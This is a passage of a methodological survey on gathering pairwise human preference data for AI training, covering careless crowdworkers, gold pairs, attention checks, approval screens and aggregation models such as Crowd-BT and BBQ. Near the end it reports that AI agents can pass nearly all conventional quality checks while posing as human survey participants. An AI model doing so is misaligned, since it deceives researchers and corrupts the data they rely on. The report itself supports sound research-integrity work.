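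Differences in attention can also be mistaken for differences in taste. In the last row of the table, the workers who read the outputs have identical tastes, but workers still match their own earlier answers almost eight points more often than they match each other, because some are more attentive than others. Before attributing such a gap to taste, a researcher should check whether it persists among workers who do well on gold pairs.

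*Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (Liu, Cai and colleagues, 2025) also describes careless workers who respond to a difference in quality, but more weakly than a careful reader would. It models this by multiplying the gap between the two outputs' Bradley–Terry scores by a number between 0 and 1. Compare a skimmer, for whom that number is 0.4, with a worker who flips a coin on 60% of pairs. On a pair where careful judges prefer A 66% of the time, both choose A about 56–57% of the time. On a gold pair where careful judges choose the better output 99% of the time, the skimmer is right 86% of the time and the coin-flipper only 70%. Gold pairs can therefore make skimmers look more attentive than they are on hard comparisons. Gold pairs should at least resemble the ordinary task, as the same researchers recommend, so that workers cannot recognise them and try harder.

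Repeating a pair is an imperfect check for carelessness because workers may remember their first answer, especially if they gave it a few minutes earlier. After a long gap, attentive people may waver or change their minds. Liu and colleagues, in their work on self-consistency, expect little wavering, but ten people in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) favoured the same chatbot reply only 68% of the time after three days. Without gold pairs, therefore, frequent changes of answer are weak evidence of carelessness.

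A high repeat rate does not prove that someone read the outputs. A worker who always picks the longer reply will be consistent, even after the swap, and will pass any gold pair in which the better reply is longer. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest also rewording an item without changing its meaning. If an answer is stable on exact repeats but changes with the wording, the worker may have made up a preference from whatever was most noticeable at the time.

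### What averaging recovers

Researchers can often find the better output without knowing why workers disagree. Suppose 66% of votes go to A, and A is also what most attentive judges prefer. One vote is right 66% of the time. A majority of three is right if all three workers choose A or exactly two do:

0.66³ + 3 × 0.66² × 0.34 = 73%

| Workers | 1 | 3 | 5 | 9 | 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority is right | 66% | 73% | 78% | 84% | 95% |

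These figures hold for all three crowds in the first table. When workers are careless, more of them are needed to get a reliable answer. If attentive judges prefer A 90% of the time, a majority of three attentive workers is right 97% of the time. When workers judge only 40% of pairs, even a majority of 25 is right slightly less often. As a rough rule, the number of workers needed grows with 1/q², where q is the share of pairs they judge, so halving q quadruples the number.

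Averaging the votes shows which output wins but not by how much. A 90% preference corresponds to a gap of 2.2 between the outputs' Bradley–Terry scores, while a 66% vote share corresponds to a gap of 0.66. A reward model fitted to the careless crowd's votes would therefore underestimate the difference by more than two-thirds. If tastes are split, a large enough sample will identify the bigger group's favourite, but calling that answer "right" ignores the people who prefer the other output.

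When every worker clicks at random, a majority vote of 25 is no more reliable than a coin flip. Adding more votes can make the result worse if careless workers share a bias. Suppose workers who read both replies prefer A 70% of the time, but those who skip the reading always choose B because it is longer. If workers skip the reading 60% of the time, A gets only 28% of the votes. A majority of three then picks A 19% of the time, and a majority of 25 about 1% of the time.

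Majority voting also magnifies small biases. If a habit of favouring long replies moves the votes on an evenly matched pair from 50–50 to 60–40, the majority of 25 raters will favour the longer reply about 85% of the time. *Crowdsourcing Subjective Annotations Using Pairwise Comparisons Reduces Bias and Error* (Narimanzadeh, Badie-Modiri and colleagues, 2023) reports a related effect in a simulation of people judging qualities such as how toxic a comment is. Majority votes on single items tended to inflate the raters' shared bias. When the simulated raters instead compared two items, and the results were combined with the Elo system used to rate chess players, the bias remained but was inflated less, and spam had less effect.

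Real inconsistency may also bias the results. Ghafouri and colleagues analysed ratings of how harmful single prompts were, on a scale from 0 to 100. The less consistent half of raters gave ratings about 13 points lower on average, and removing highly inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. They report that inconsistencies persisted among people who passed attention checks. But random answers on such a scale average about 50, so they would lower the ratings of very harmful prompts even if the careless raters had no bias. In a forced choice with shuffled positions, random answers only pull the vote towards 50–50. The study therefore gives a reason to test whether errors cancel out in pairwise data, but it doesn't measure how often they fail to.

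### Estimating worker quality from the votes

Researchers could score the workers if they knew the right answers, and they could work out the answers if they knew which workers to trust. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) addresses this circular problem in medical records, where several observers may record different answers for the same patient. Its method uses expectation-maximisation (EM) to estimate each observer's error rates without knowing the patient's true answer. EM alternates between estimating the hidden answers from the current error rates and re-estimating the error rates from those answers, until the estimates settle.

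*Learning Whom to Trust with MACE* (Hovy, Berg-Kirkpatrick and colleagues, 2013) treats each answer as either the true label or "spamming", in which the worker picks from a personal set of favourite labels without regard to the item. Spamming covers people who always choose the first option as well as those who choose at random. On three Mechanical Turk language tasks with known answers, the trust scores from the best version of the model had a correlation of 0.90 or 0.91 with workers' true accuracy. A worker's average Cohen's kappa with the others was less reliable, with correlations of 0.70, 0.80 and 0.13. The lowest came from a task where nearly everyone gave the same correct labels, which drives kappa down.

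MACE assumes that an attentive worker is always right, which is reasonable for facts but not for close comparisons. In the first crowd above, everyone reads and 66% prefer A, which gives 55.1% agreement. If attentive workers never differed, 68% of the answers would have to be coin flips to produce the same agreement.

Hovy and colleagues also warn against deleting the workers who agree least with the others. This always raises the agreement score, whatever the quality of their work, and there is no natural point to stop. The same caution applies to the rise in alpha that Gienapp and colleagues got by removing their lowest-scoring workers.

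A model for preferences has to allow attentive people to disagree. *Pairwise Ranking Aggregation in a Crowdsourced Setting* (Chen, Bennett and colleagues, 2013) does this with Crowd-BT, which combines the Bradley–Terry model with a quality score η for each worker. If b is the Bradley–Terry probability that A beats B, the worker votes for A with probability ηb + (1 − η)(1 − b). The score η is 1 for a perfect worker, 0.5 for a random clicker, and 0 for a worker who reliably gives the reverse of the expected answer. Setting q = 2η − 1 turns this into the coin-flip model, except that q can now be negative.

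In one simulation by Chen and colleagues, η, the probability that a worker orders a pair correctly, averaged 0.67. Crowd-BT ordered 87% of item pairs correctly, compared with 80% for the ordinary Bradley–Terry model. When η averaged only 0.33, Crowd-BT ordered 11% correctly if every worker's η was initially set to 1, and 90% if the initial values came from each worker's score on five gold pairs, whose correct order was known. Workers who are mostly wrong can give the same answers as workers who are mostly right when the true ranking is reversed, so outside information is needed to distinguish the two cases.

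The gain was smaller with real workers. On CrowdFlower, 624 people judged which of two texts was harder to read, making 12,728 judgements in total. Crowd-BT ordered 69.8% of document pairs correctly at its best setting, against 68.2% for Bradley–Terry. Taking a majority vote on each pair before fitting the scores did worst, at 67.0%. The study had reference answers for reading difficulty, so the comparison does not show how well Crowd-BT handles differences in taste.

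### A 2026 version and its results

Aczel, Theis and Wattenhofer (2026), in *Efficient Bayesian Inference from Noisy Pairwise Comparisons*, built a newer model called BBQ directly on the coin-flip formula. Each worker has a q between 0 and 1, and each item has a positive skill score λ. An attentive worker prefers item i to item j with probability λᵢ/(λᵢ + λⱼ), which is the Bradley–Terry model in another form. Fitting BBQ means repeating three calculations:

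1. For every vote, estimate the probability γ that it was a real judgement. If b is the current probability that the chosen item wins, γ = qb / (qb + (1 − q)/2).
2. Update each worker's q. This is roughly the average γ of that worker's votes, adjusted by a starting assumption that most workers are good.
3. Update each item's skill. Add up the item's wins, weighting each by its γ, and divide by a sum over its comparisons in which each one counts for γ/(λᵢ + λⱼ). A further starting assumption keeps the scores from becoming extreme.

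For a worker with a q of 0.8, γ is 0.88 for a vote for an item with a 95% chance of winning and 0.29 for a vote for its opponent. On a closer pair, with chances of 70% and 30%, the values are 0.85 and 0.71, so an unexpected vote counts much less against the worker.

This difference adds up over many choices. If a worker clicks at random on 40 pairs and picks the favourite in half of them, that worker's q settles near 0.46 when every pair is a 95–5 contest, but near 0.81 when every pair is 70–30. These figures hold the skill scores fixed and use Aczel and colleagues' starting assumption about workers. Like an expert check, a model that learns from votes therefore needs some clear comparisons to detect careless workers.

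The researchers tested BBQ on 4,074 comparisons of compressed images. Raters saw an original image and chose which of two compressed versions looked more similar to it. Fifty raters had passed tests of colour vision, contrast sensitivity and display quality and completed practice comparisons, and 62 others had not. The team drew 10,000 random samples of the raters and counted how often each method's top-ranked system matched the top system on the official leaderboard of an image-compression contest.

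| Method | Screened raters | Unscreened raters | Both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry | 98.9% | 23.6% | 75.3% |
| Crowd-BT | 97.2% | 32.4% | 85.5% |
| BBQ | 99.9% | 61.4% | 99.3% |

With unscreened raters, BBQ was much better at finding the winner but barely improved the rest of the ranking. Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings match exactly, was about 0.84 for every method with unscreened raters and 0.92 with screened ones. Screening therefore improved the full ranking more than any of the methods did. It covered eyesight and equipment as well as practice, so the unscreened raters' low scores may not have come from carelessness.

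The paper discloses that Aczel and Theis worked at the time for Mabyduck, a company that offers ranking and rater evaluation based on Bradley–Terry models, and that Mabyduck paid for the image study. The gains were smaller on comparisons of language models. On HUMAINE, a dataset of more than 100,000 such comparisons, BBQ found the leading model in 98.5% of samples and ordinary Bradley–Terry in 97.4%. On MT-Bench, a smaller chatbot dataset, all three methods always found the leading model.

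Crowd-BT and BBQ both score workers against a single ranking, so they can score a worker with unusual taste as unreliable. If most people like detailed replies and one worker consistently prefers short ones, BBQ will give that worker a low q and give their votes little weight. Crowd-BT may give the worker an η near 0 and count each vote for a short reply as evidence for the long one. Before discarding anyone, a researcher can show the low-scoring workers some of their earlier pairs again, with the order swapped. Random clickers will repeat about half of their choices, while people with a steady minority taste will repeat nearly all of them.

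## Experiments on approval rates and other worker screens

Screening workers by approval rate costs a researcher almost nothing, which helps explain why it is so common. In *The Perils of Using Mechanical Turk to Evaluate Open-Ended Text Generation*, Karpinska, Akoury and Iyyer (2021) tested whether it works by having Mechanical Turk workers rate the same stories under progressively stricter screens. The workers used a rating scale instead of choosing between two outputs, so the agreement figures do not transfer directly to pairwise preference judgements. The findings about who passes the screens apply more readily, since researchers have used the same filters for both kinds of task.

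The team first surveyed 45 papers from three language-technology conferences between 2018 and 2020 that used Mechanical Turk to evaluate machine-written stories, puns, paraphrases and similar text. Of these, 24 used five-point rating scales and 23 had workers rank two or more outputs. In 32 papers the researchers did not say how they screened workers, and in 35 they did not report pay. Those who described a screen usually required an approval rate of at least 90 to 99% and between 500 and 5,000 accepted tasks. Only 11 papers mentioned a restriction to English-speaking countries or a language test, although all the text was in English.

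### Four levels of screening

Karpinska and colleagues took 200 writing prompts from a Reddit forum, each with a user-written story, and cut the stories to at most 150 words. Three workers rated each story from 1 to 5 for grammar, coherence, relevance to the prompt and likability, for 20 cents a story. The researchers ran the task without any screen, then added one screen at a time, with different workers in each run. They later repeated the fully screened run on two other days. The table gives Krippendorff's alpha for each run.

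| Screens | Grammar | Coherence | Relevance | Likability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.13 | 0.02 |
| Approval rate above 90% | 0.07 | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.08 |
| Also at least 1,000 accepted tasks | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.18 | 0.07 |
| Also in an English-speaking country | 0.21 | 0.14 | 0.27 | 0.11 |
| All screens, second day | −0.03 | −0.03 | 0.02 | −0.04 |
| All screens, third day | 0.18 | 0.13 | 0.26 | 0.07 |

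Screening workers by approval rate and experience made almost no difference to agreement. When the researchers added the country screen, agreement rose on all four qualities, but on the second day it fell to between −0.04 and 0.02, lower on every quality than with no screens. On the third day it was nearly back to its first level. Since the researchers ran each of the weaker screens only once, we can't tell how much of the difference in agreement comes from the screens and how much from who happened to be working that day.

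The ratings themselves provide better evidence for the country screen. In another run, the researchers kept the approval and experience requirements but admitted only workers from countries where English is not the main language. Those workers rated the stories' coherence 3.45 on average, compared with averages of 3.92 to 4.11 on the three days with workers from English-speaking countries.

The second day's agreement is about what we would expect from workers who ignored the stories and tended to give high marks. Grammar ratings that day averaged 3.86, with a standard deviation of 0.92. Marks from 1 to 5 given in shares of 1, 7, 23, 43 and 26% would have roughly that average and spread. Three workers choosing at random in those shares would all give the same mark 11% of the time, which is the sum of the cubed shares. The three actual workers matched on 10.5% of the stories.

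But a low alpha does not show that workers failed to read, because a more careful group had no higher alpha on the same stories. The researchers recruited three English teachers through personal contacts and paid them $125 each to rate all 200 human-written stories and, a week later, 200 machine-written ones. On the human stories, the teachers' alpha was 0.19 for grammar, 0.14 for coherence, 0.25 for relevance and −0.01 for likability, all equal to or slightly below the first-day workers' scores. Yet all three teachers gave the same grammar mark to 35.5% of the stories, compared with 15.5% for the first-day workers. The teachers' grammar marks were mostly high, averaging 4.50, and such a skew lowers alpha.

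### Workers too fast to have read the stories

Working times gave clearer evidence of carelessness. Mechanical Turk reports how long a worker held each task, but some workers accept several tasks at once and do them one after another, which inflates the figure. Karpinska and colleagues instead measured the time between one submission and the next. The platform reported that one worker averaged 360 seconds per story, but the actual average was 22 seconds, with a median of 13. The fastest teacher took about four times as long.

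When the researchers removed every worker whose median time was under 40 seconds, they lost about 42% of the ratings on average, and between 20% and 72% in individual runs. Forty seconds is a lenient limit for reading up to 150 words and making four judgements. A few workers can also badly distort the results, because most rated only one or two stories while a handful rated more than half of the stories in a run. Workers who held several tasks at once were often among those who rated the most.

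A stricter approval screen did not keep the fast workers out. Even when the researchers required a 99% approval rate and 10,000 accepted tasks, the 40-second rule removed 35% of the ratings.

On the second day, removing the fast workers raised the average coherence rating from 3.92 to 4.33, close to the teachers' 4.38. The average relevance rating hardly changed, from 3.71 to 3.74. The researchers did not report alpha because too many ratings were missing after the removal, so the experiment does not show whether the slower workers agreed with each other any better.

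### A clear average difference with little agreement

The machine-written stories came from GPT-2, a 2019 language model far weaker than current ones, and many soon strayed from the prompt. Fully screened workers who saw only these stories rated them 3.82 for coherence and 3.44 for relevance. How these scores compared with those for human writing depended on which day the human stories were rated. The first-day workers had rated the human stories significantly higher on both measures. The second-day workers had given the human stories about the same coherence score as the GPT-2 stories received, and the third-day workers had given them about the same relevance score.

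The teachers also rated the two sets separately, but they told them apart easily, giving the human stories an average of 3.82 for relevance and the GPT-2 stories 2.54. Three certified teachers hired through Upwork, a freelance platform, also rated the human stories as more coherent, relevant and likable. Hiring teachers did not cost much more. Rating 200 stories cost $144 on Mechanical Turk, $187.50 with the first group of teachers and $262.50 through Upwork.

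Another group of Mechanical Turk workers saw a human story and a GPT-2 story for the same prompt together, and rated both.

| Quality | Human average | GPT-2 average | Alpha, human stories | Alpha, GPT-2 stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammar | 3.83 | 3.82 | 0.13 | 0.10 |
| Coherence | 3.83 | 3.39 | 0.07 | 0.04 |
| Relevance | 3.49 | 2.70 | 0.20 | 0.06 |
| Likability | 3.48 | 2.99 | 0.03 | −0.04 |

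When workers saw human and generated stories side by side, they rated the human stories clearly higher on everything except grammar, where the teachers had also found no difference. Karpinska and colleagues suggest that people who see only incoherent text become more generous, and that they correct their standard when they see a human story beside it. The teachers reported needing 10 to 20 stories to settle on a standard, far more than most of the crowdworkers rated. In a pairwise comparison, workers have a reference point from the first item.

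Even so, agreement stayed low. This is possible because alpha was calculated separately for human and GPT-2 stories. Each score measures whether workers agree on which stories are better than others of the same kind, so the gap between the two kinds does not affect it.

Each average also combines 600 ratings, so most of the error in individual ratings cancels out. Relevance ratings had a standard deviation of 1.26, so the standard error of the difference between the two averages is about 1.26 × √(2/600), or 0.07. The observed difference of 0.79 is about 11 times that.

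Calculating alpha over all 400 stories together would not have raised it much. If workers agreed only that human stories deserve 0.79 points more for relevance, that shared judgement would add (0.79/2)² = 0.16 to the variance of the ratings, and everything else would contribute 1.26² = 1.59. Alpha with squared penalties would then be about 0.16/1.75, or 0.09.

We can roughly convert these ratings into pairwise preferences. If a worker's two relevance ratings vary independently, their difference has a standard deviation of 1.26 × √2, or 1.78. If that difference is normally distributed, the human story would get the higher rating 67% of the time, and two workers would agree on the winner 56% of the time. For coherence, where the gap is smaller, these figures would be 61% and 52%. This calculation ignores ties and probably understates agreement somewhat, because a worker who rates one story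 generously tends to rate the other generously too. A forced-choice study of these stories could well have found the right winner even though agreement between workers was close to chance.

Raters can show a clear average difference and still agree poorly without being careless. The teachers' alpha for likability was −0.01 on the human stories and −0.07 on the GPT-2 stories, yet on average they rated the human stories 0.73 points more likable. Two of the teachers later discussed 60 cases on which they had disagreed most about grammar, coherence or relevance. Some disagreements were lapses that disappeared when they rated the stories again, and others arose because one teacher had missed a reference. After discussion, they reached consensus on 80% of the stories they still disputed.

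### Why approval rates separate workers so poorly

An approval rate can identify careless workers only if requesters, the people who post tasks, reject careless work, and they seldom do. Karpinska and colleagues cite an estimate that 95% of Mechanical Turk workers have an approval rate of 98% or above, so a screen set at 98% removes about one worker in twenty. If 40 of 100 workers are careless and all five workers the screen removes are among them, 35 of the remaining 95, or 37%, are still careless. If requesters reject only one careless submission in a hundred, a worker who never reads the tasks will have an approval rate of 99%.

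Requesters have reasons to be lenient when approving work. Workers surveyed for *Incorporating Worker Perspectives into MTurk Annotation Practices for NLP* (2023) complained about automatic or unexplained rejections that left them unpaid. They avoid requesters with low approval rates, so a strict requester may struggle to find workers. Rejections are even harder to justify in preference tasks, because the requester usually can't point to a wrong answer.

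Matherly (2019) examined this leniency in five studies with 1,875 Mechanical Turk workers. Generous evaluations made workers' reputations almost indistinguishable, except at the extreme of the scale and for workers with special status markers. *Boomerang* (2019) proposes a system that gives requesters a reason to rate honestly. Workers whom a requester rates highly get early access to that requester's later tasks, so a requester who inflates a careless worker's rating is likely to get that worker again.

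More recently, *Why you shouldn't trust data collected on MTurk* (Kay, 2025) used survey questions instead of comparisons. Participants responded to 27 pairs of contradictory statements, such as "I talk a lot" and "I rarely talk". People who agree with one statement should disagree with the other, so the responses should correlate negatively. Among 600 Mechanical Turk workers with more than 500 completed tasks and an approval rate above 95%, 26 of the 27 correlations were significantly positive. The count was the same among 400 unscreened workers. On Prolific, 23 were significantly negative.

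In Kay's data, 61% of the screened workers failed at least one of three common tests for careless answering, compared with 47% of the unscreened workers. The two samples were collected seven months apart, so the approval screen may not have caused the difference, but it did not keep careless workers out. Kay attributes the correlations to many of these workers giving the same or nearly the same answer to every question. Purely random answers would have pulled the correlations towards zero.

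The thresholds in Kay's study follow earlier work by Peer, Vosgerau and Acquisti. The Psychonomic Society's *High quality MTurk data* describes two experiments they ran on attention checks and on restricting studies to workers with high reputations. Kay acknowledges that data collected many years ago, before the platform's quality declined, might have looked better.

Researchers still use approval screens on Prolific, but their thresholds vary widely. *I wanted it to feel more personal* (2026), a study of people who customise chatbots, required a 100% approval rate and still excluded 28 people who appeared to have used AI to answer. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) required only 80%, but recruited fact checkers from a pool that Prolific had already vetted. It excluded four of 424 participants for failing attention checks.

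### The same preference test in a laboratory and online

*Can we trust online crowdworkers?* used pairwise preference judgements to test whether online workers do worse than people in a laboratory. The study had 24 participants in a room in Stockholm, 24 on Prolific and 24 on Mechanical Turk. They watched pairs of videos of an animated character whose gestures came from two versions of a computer model. For each of 15 ordinary pairs, they chose the video with the more human-like movements or said that the two were equal. The Mechanical Turk workers needed an approval rate of 98% and 10,000 accepted tasks.

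The researchers had predicted that the laboratory group would show different preferences and agree more closely, but they found no significant difference between the groups in preferences, in agreement between people or in how consistent each person was. The groups also spent similar amounts of time on each pair and did about equally well on the attention checks. These results count against the view that online workers are always much more careless than people under supervision, though with only 24 people in each group, a moderate difference in agreement could have gone undetected.

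Good pay may have been part of the reason. The online participants could earn about $9.40 for a 20-minute task, or $28 an hour, and more than half of that was a bonus for passing most of the attention checks. An earlier study by some of the same researchers paid $9 an hour, and over three-quarters of its Mechanical Turk workers timed out or failed the checks. But the earlier checks were less explicit, so the improvement can't be credited to pay alone. The comparison also has no unscreened workers, so it can't show whether the approval screen helped.

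Cuskley and Sulik (2024) argue in *The Burden for High-Quality Online Data Collection Lies With Researchers* that researchers should not blame the platform for poor data. They say that good online data takes considerable work and investment in experimental design, and that using Mechanical Turk rigorously may cost as much as an in-person study. The laboratory comparison fits their argument, since well-paid Mechanical Turk workers did about as well as everyone else. Kay's results are harder to reconcile with it, because participants on all three platforms answered the same survey for the same $1.15, but only those on Mechanical Turk contradicted themselves on nearly every pair of statements.

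### Choosing workers by how they perform

Instead of relying on past approvals, a researcher can test workers on the kind of task they will be doing. Zhang, Mille and colleagues (2022), in *A Needle in a Haystack*, did this for people who evaluate summaries. They began with 200 Mechanical Turk workers in the United States, all with an approval rate of at least 99% and more than 1,000 accepted tasks, and narrowed them down in three steps:

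1. Workers judged three summaries on six yes-or-no questions, such as whether a summary captured the most important information. The researchers compared these answers with their own. An attention check eliminated 62 workers, and only 26 of the others made no more than one mistake.
2. The researchers invited these 26 to a longer task, which involved scoring 40 summaries from 1 to 10. Twelve finished it.
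3. In the final task, workers read a reference summary with four other summaries. They scored from 1 to 5 how fully the reference covered the information in each summary, and how fully each summary covered the reference. Eight of the twelve completed all 30 sets within a week.

Those eight workers, 4% of the original 200, reached an alpha of 0.534 on the final task. Another 276 workers who had met only the basic requirements reached 0.080 on the same task. The gap shows that a 99% approval rate did little to ensure agreement. Zhang and colleagues also rejected nobody's work, so approval rates did not fall even for the 62 workers who failed the attention check.

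Filtering the 276 workers afterwards was less successful. The researchers kept only the 25 who had spent long enough to read the texts and had finished at least three sets, but this hardly changed alpha. A time limit like Karpinska's can catch people who answer impossibly fast, but it can't show that slower workers understood the task. MACE, the model that estimates trustworthiness from the pattern of answers, raised alpha to 0.754 at its strictest setting, but only 18 of the 30 sets then had any judgements left.

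High agreement did not guarantee correct answers either. On a random sample of 50 questions, the rank correlation between the selected workers' scores and the experts' scores was 0.03. The 95% confidence interval ran from −0.61 to 0.65, so the true correlation could be strongly negative, fairly high or anything in between. The language model GPT-4 reached 0.83 on the same sample, with an interval from 0.41 to 0.96, so the experts' scores were not just noise.

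Celebi, Exley and colleagues (2026) propose a similar approach, two-stage recruitment, in *The Collection of High-Quality Online Data*. They recommend recruiting broadly for a baseline study, then inviting back only the participants who gave high-quality responses for the main study. They compared online participants with people in a laboratory and with AI agents, and found high data quality on some platforms but not on others. A companion website, Data Quality Hub, lists the checks they discuss. For example, a participant might have to copy four numbers from a short video or type an answer instead of pasting it. Researchers can also check for several responses from one device.

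None of these checks depends on which output a worker prefers, so they are less likely to select for a particular opinion than a test that compares workers' judgements with the researchers' own. But someone could pass all of them without the skill or patience to compare two long replies, so for difficult tasks the baseline study should include some of the actual comparisons.

AI agents may make this kind of screening less dependable. *Artificial-Intelligence-Mediated Contamination in Online Research*, a 2026 article, warns that agents can now pass nearly all conventional quality checks. Phelim Bradley, Prolific's chief executive, argues in an open letter that the problem is still mostly hypothetical. Prolific recruited 5,200 participants on ten platforms and detected agents in at most 1% of responses outside Mechanical Turk. Yet when the company ran real agents through the same survey, the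 agents matched or beat the average person on nearly every quality measure. Prolific has a commercial interest in the low figure, which also leaves out any agents the company failed to detect. Hidden AI use could even raise agreement, because workers who all consult the same model might give similar answers.

### Selecting workers because they agree

If researchers keep only the workers who agree with each other, agreement will rise even when nobody has read the outputs. Suppose 160 people click at random on four forced-choice pairs. There are 16 possible sequences of answers, so about ten people will give any particular sequence. A researcher who kept only those ten could report perfect agreement, but the ten would agree 50% of the time on the next four pairs.

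Researchers can keep lucky matches from inflating agreement by selecting workers on one set of items and measuring their agreement on another. Zhang and colleagues did this, so lucky matches during selection cannot explain their alpha of 0.534. Gienapp and colleagues used the same answers for both steps, so lucky matches may account for some of the rise in their alpha.

New items do not solve the problem when tastes differ. Suppose 60% of people always prefer the shorter of two replies and 40% always prefer the longer. Two people chosen at random will agree 52% of the time. If a researcher who likes short replies gives applicants a few test comparisons and hires only those who make the same choices the researcher would, the new workers will agree on every later pair, but only because the test excluded everyone who prefers long replies.

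Tardy, Roze and Poupet (2023), in *LC-Score*, tested whether removing workers with low agreement makes the results more reliable. Twenty-six Mechanical Turk workers ranked French news articles, three at a time, by how easy they were to understand. This is close to a pairwise task, since ranking three articles also orders each pair among them. Three workers ranked each of the 192 sets. An article's score was the percentage of times it came first minus the percentage of times it came last.

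To measure reliability, the researchers randomly split the judgements in half, used each half to score the articles and correlated the two sets of scores. Over 1,000 splits, the correlation averaged 0.65. It did not rise when they excluded the workers who least often gave the same answer as others, whatever the cutoff.

Tardy and colleagues argue that disagreement among workers can make the scores more accurate. When two articles are equally difficult, about half the workers should favour each one, which gives the articles similar scores. Removing the workers on one side would make equally difficult articles receive different scores.

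The result is weaker evidence in favour of the excluded workers than it may seem, because having fewer judgements lowers reliability, whoever made the discarded ones. The Spearman–Brown formula predicts how a correlation r changes with the amount of data. If a random quarter of the judgements is lost, the new correlation is 0.75r/(1 − 0.25r), which takes 0.65 down to 0.58. If reliability had stayed at 0.65 after the researchers excluded a quarter of the judgements, the excluded workers would have been less reliable than average, but the gain from removing them would only have roughly offset the loss from having fewer judgements.

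## Experiments on attention checks and gold pairs

Selecting workers because they agree with each other, or with the researcher, can exclude people with unusual tastes. Attention checks and gold pairs carry less of that risk, because every careful worker should give the same answer whatever they like to read. But a worker who clicks at random passes a check with two options half the time, and three in a row 12.5% of the time. If a researcher sets ten of these checks and allows up to two misses, a random clicker still passes 5.5% of the time, because 56 of the 1,024 possible sequences of answers contain at least eight right ones.

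Random clickers are less likely to pass a check that has more answer options. If an item tells workers to choose a particular point on a five-point scale, a random clicker has a 20% chance of passing it and a 0.8% chance of passing three such items. A gold pair on the same scale is easier to pass by luck because two of the five answers favour the better output. A random click therefore passes 40% of the time if the researcher ignores the strength of the preference.

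The table compares three workers on gold pairs with two options. The second worker judges 40% of pairs and guesses at random on the rest. The careful worker gets one gold pair in 20 wrong.

| Worker | One pair | 3 of 3 | At least 8 of 10 | At least 16 of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clicks at random | 50% | 12.5% | 5.5% | 0.6% |
| Judges 40% of pairs | 70% | 34% | 38% | 24% |
| Careful | 95% | 86% | 99% | 99.7% |

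Suppose 30 workers in 100 click at random and 70 are careful. Requiring three correct answers out of three reduces the random clickers to 6% of those who pass, but it also turns away one careful worker in seven. Requiring 16 out of 20 reduces them to about one in 400 of those who pass and turns away almost no careful workers. About a third of workers like the one in the middle row, who reads some of the time, pass the first rule, and about a quarter pass the second.

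The chatbot study gave workers two tries at four gold pairs, which would have admitted about 12% of random clickers, twice as many as one try would have. But a researcher who discards everyone with a single failure will lose many good workers, because a careful worker who misses one check in 20 has a 40% chance of missing at least one of ten checks.

Passing an attention check that says "select Response 1" shows only that the worker read that instruction. The worker may not have read either response, and may be unable to judge the real pairs even after reading them.

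### Gold pairs compared with instructed checks

Liu and colleagues set two criteria for a good golden question. Its answer should be highly certain, and it should have the same format as the ordinary items and come from the same kind of material. Their example of a pair that is too uncertain is two replies to a question about the history of the bed. Both describe a progression from simple ancient platforms to modern adjustable beds, and neither is clearly better.

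The criteria come from a model of pay in which a company offers a base wage, plus a bonus for passing a test on n gold questions, and the worker decides how much effort to make after seeing the terms. Adding questions makes the test more accurate, but it also lets workers who can score well above the pass mark try less hard and still be confident of passing. If the pass mark is 80%, a worker who gets 95% of gold pairs right when reading them could flip a coin on 22 out of 100 and still earn the bonus about 96% of the time.

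To prevent this, the company has to set the pass mark close to the standard it wants, where luck has the most influence on the result. Liu and colleagues proved that the variance of the pass-or-fail result then shrinks in proportion to 1/√(n log n), where n is the number of gold questions, whereas it would shrink exponentially if workers' effort were fixed. Going from 10 gold questions to 100 therefore cuts the variance by a factor of about 4.5. They recommend a few tens of gold questions, or up to a hundred, partly because workers can more easily learn to recognise a small set.

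Writing many gold pairs by hand is slow, so Liu and colleagues used a reward model to select pairs from six preference datasets, keeping those with predicted probabilities furthest from 50%. Among the 10% of pairs with the most extreme probabilities, the model's prediction matched the recorded preference more than 90% of the time in most of the datasets.

The reward model's selection is good enough to find candidate gold pairs but not to grade workers. If one gold pair in ten has the wrong answer marked as correct, a perfect worker will match the key on all of ten randomly chosen pairs only 35% of the time. Liu and colleagues suggest having experts review the model's selection. Experts should also look for shortcuts, because a reward model that has learned to favour long replies will tend to pick gold pairs that workers can pass by looking only at length.

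The team tested the idea with 90 workers on Prolific. Each saw nine pairs of AI replies to risky requests, such as how to avoid paying for copyrighted material, and chose the safer reply in each pair. Two of the nine pairs were checks. For 45 workers, these were gold pairs that looked like all the others. The other 45 saw the same two pairs with a sentence added to the prompt that identified the pair as an attention check and gave the response to select. Workers who passed both checks earned a bonus worth half the base pay. The researchers then compared how often the two groups chose the safer reply on the remaining seven pairs.

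| Type of check | Accuracy of workers who passed both | Accuracy of workers who failed at least one | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gold pairs | 92.2% | 81.1% | 11.1 points |
| Instructed checks | 90.3% | 83.3% | 7.0 points |

Liu and colleagues conclude that gold pairs are better at identifying good workers. The result supports that conclusion, but the experiment is too small to confirm it. The two gaps differ by 4.1 points, and with seven answers from each worker and 45 workers in each group, the standard error of that difference is at least 5 points, regardless of how many workers in each group passed or failed.

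The instructed checks also had a flaw that may have weakened them. One told workers to select a reply explaining how to make a former partner feel bad on social media, although their task was to pick the safer reply. A worker who read both replies closely but missed the added instruction would fail.

Workers who missed a gold pair still chose the safer reply 81.1% of the time on the other pairs. Under the coin-flip model, they judged at least 62% of those pairs rather than guessing, so throwing out all their answers would discard more real judgements than guesses.

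The seven ordinary pairs were fairly easy, because the researchers kept only those where a reward model gave the recorded favourite more than a 90% chance of being preferred. So the experiment shows that workers who did well on very easy pairs also tended to do well on easy ones. It doesn't show whether gold pairs predict who will judge close pairs well. It also doesn't show that the bonus made anyone work harder, since everyone could earn it.

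### Workers who pass checks and still miss errors

An older experiment shows that workers can be attentive without being competent at the task. For *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) hired native English speakers with 100% approval rates on Prolific to read news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, most of them written by language models that are now outdated. One group scored the overall quality of each text from 1 to 5, and another marked whether it contained each of ten kinds of error. Workers judged each output individually but saw two outputs for the same prompt together, so the task was similar to a pairwise comparison.

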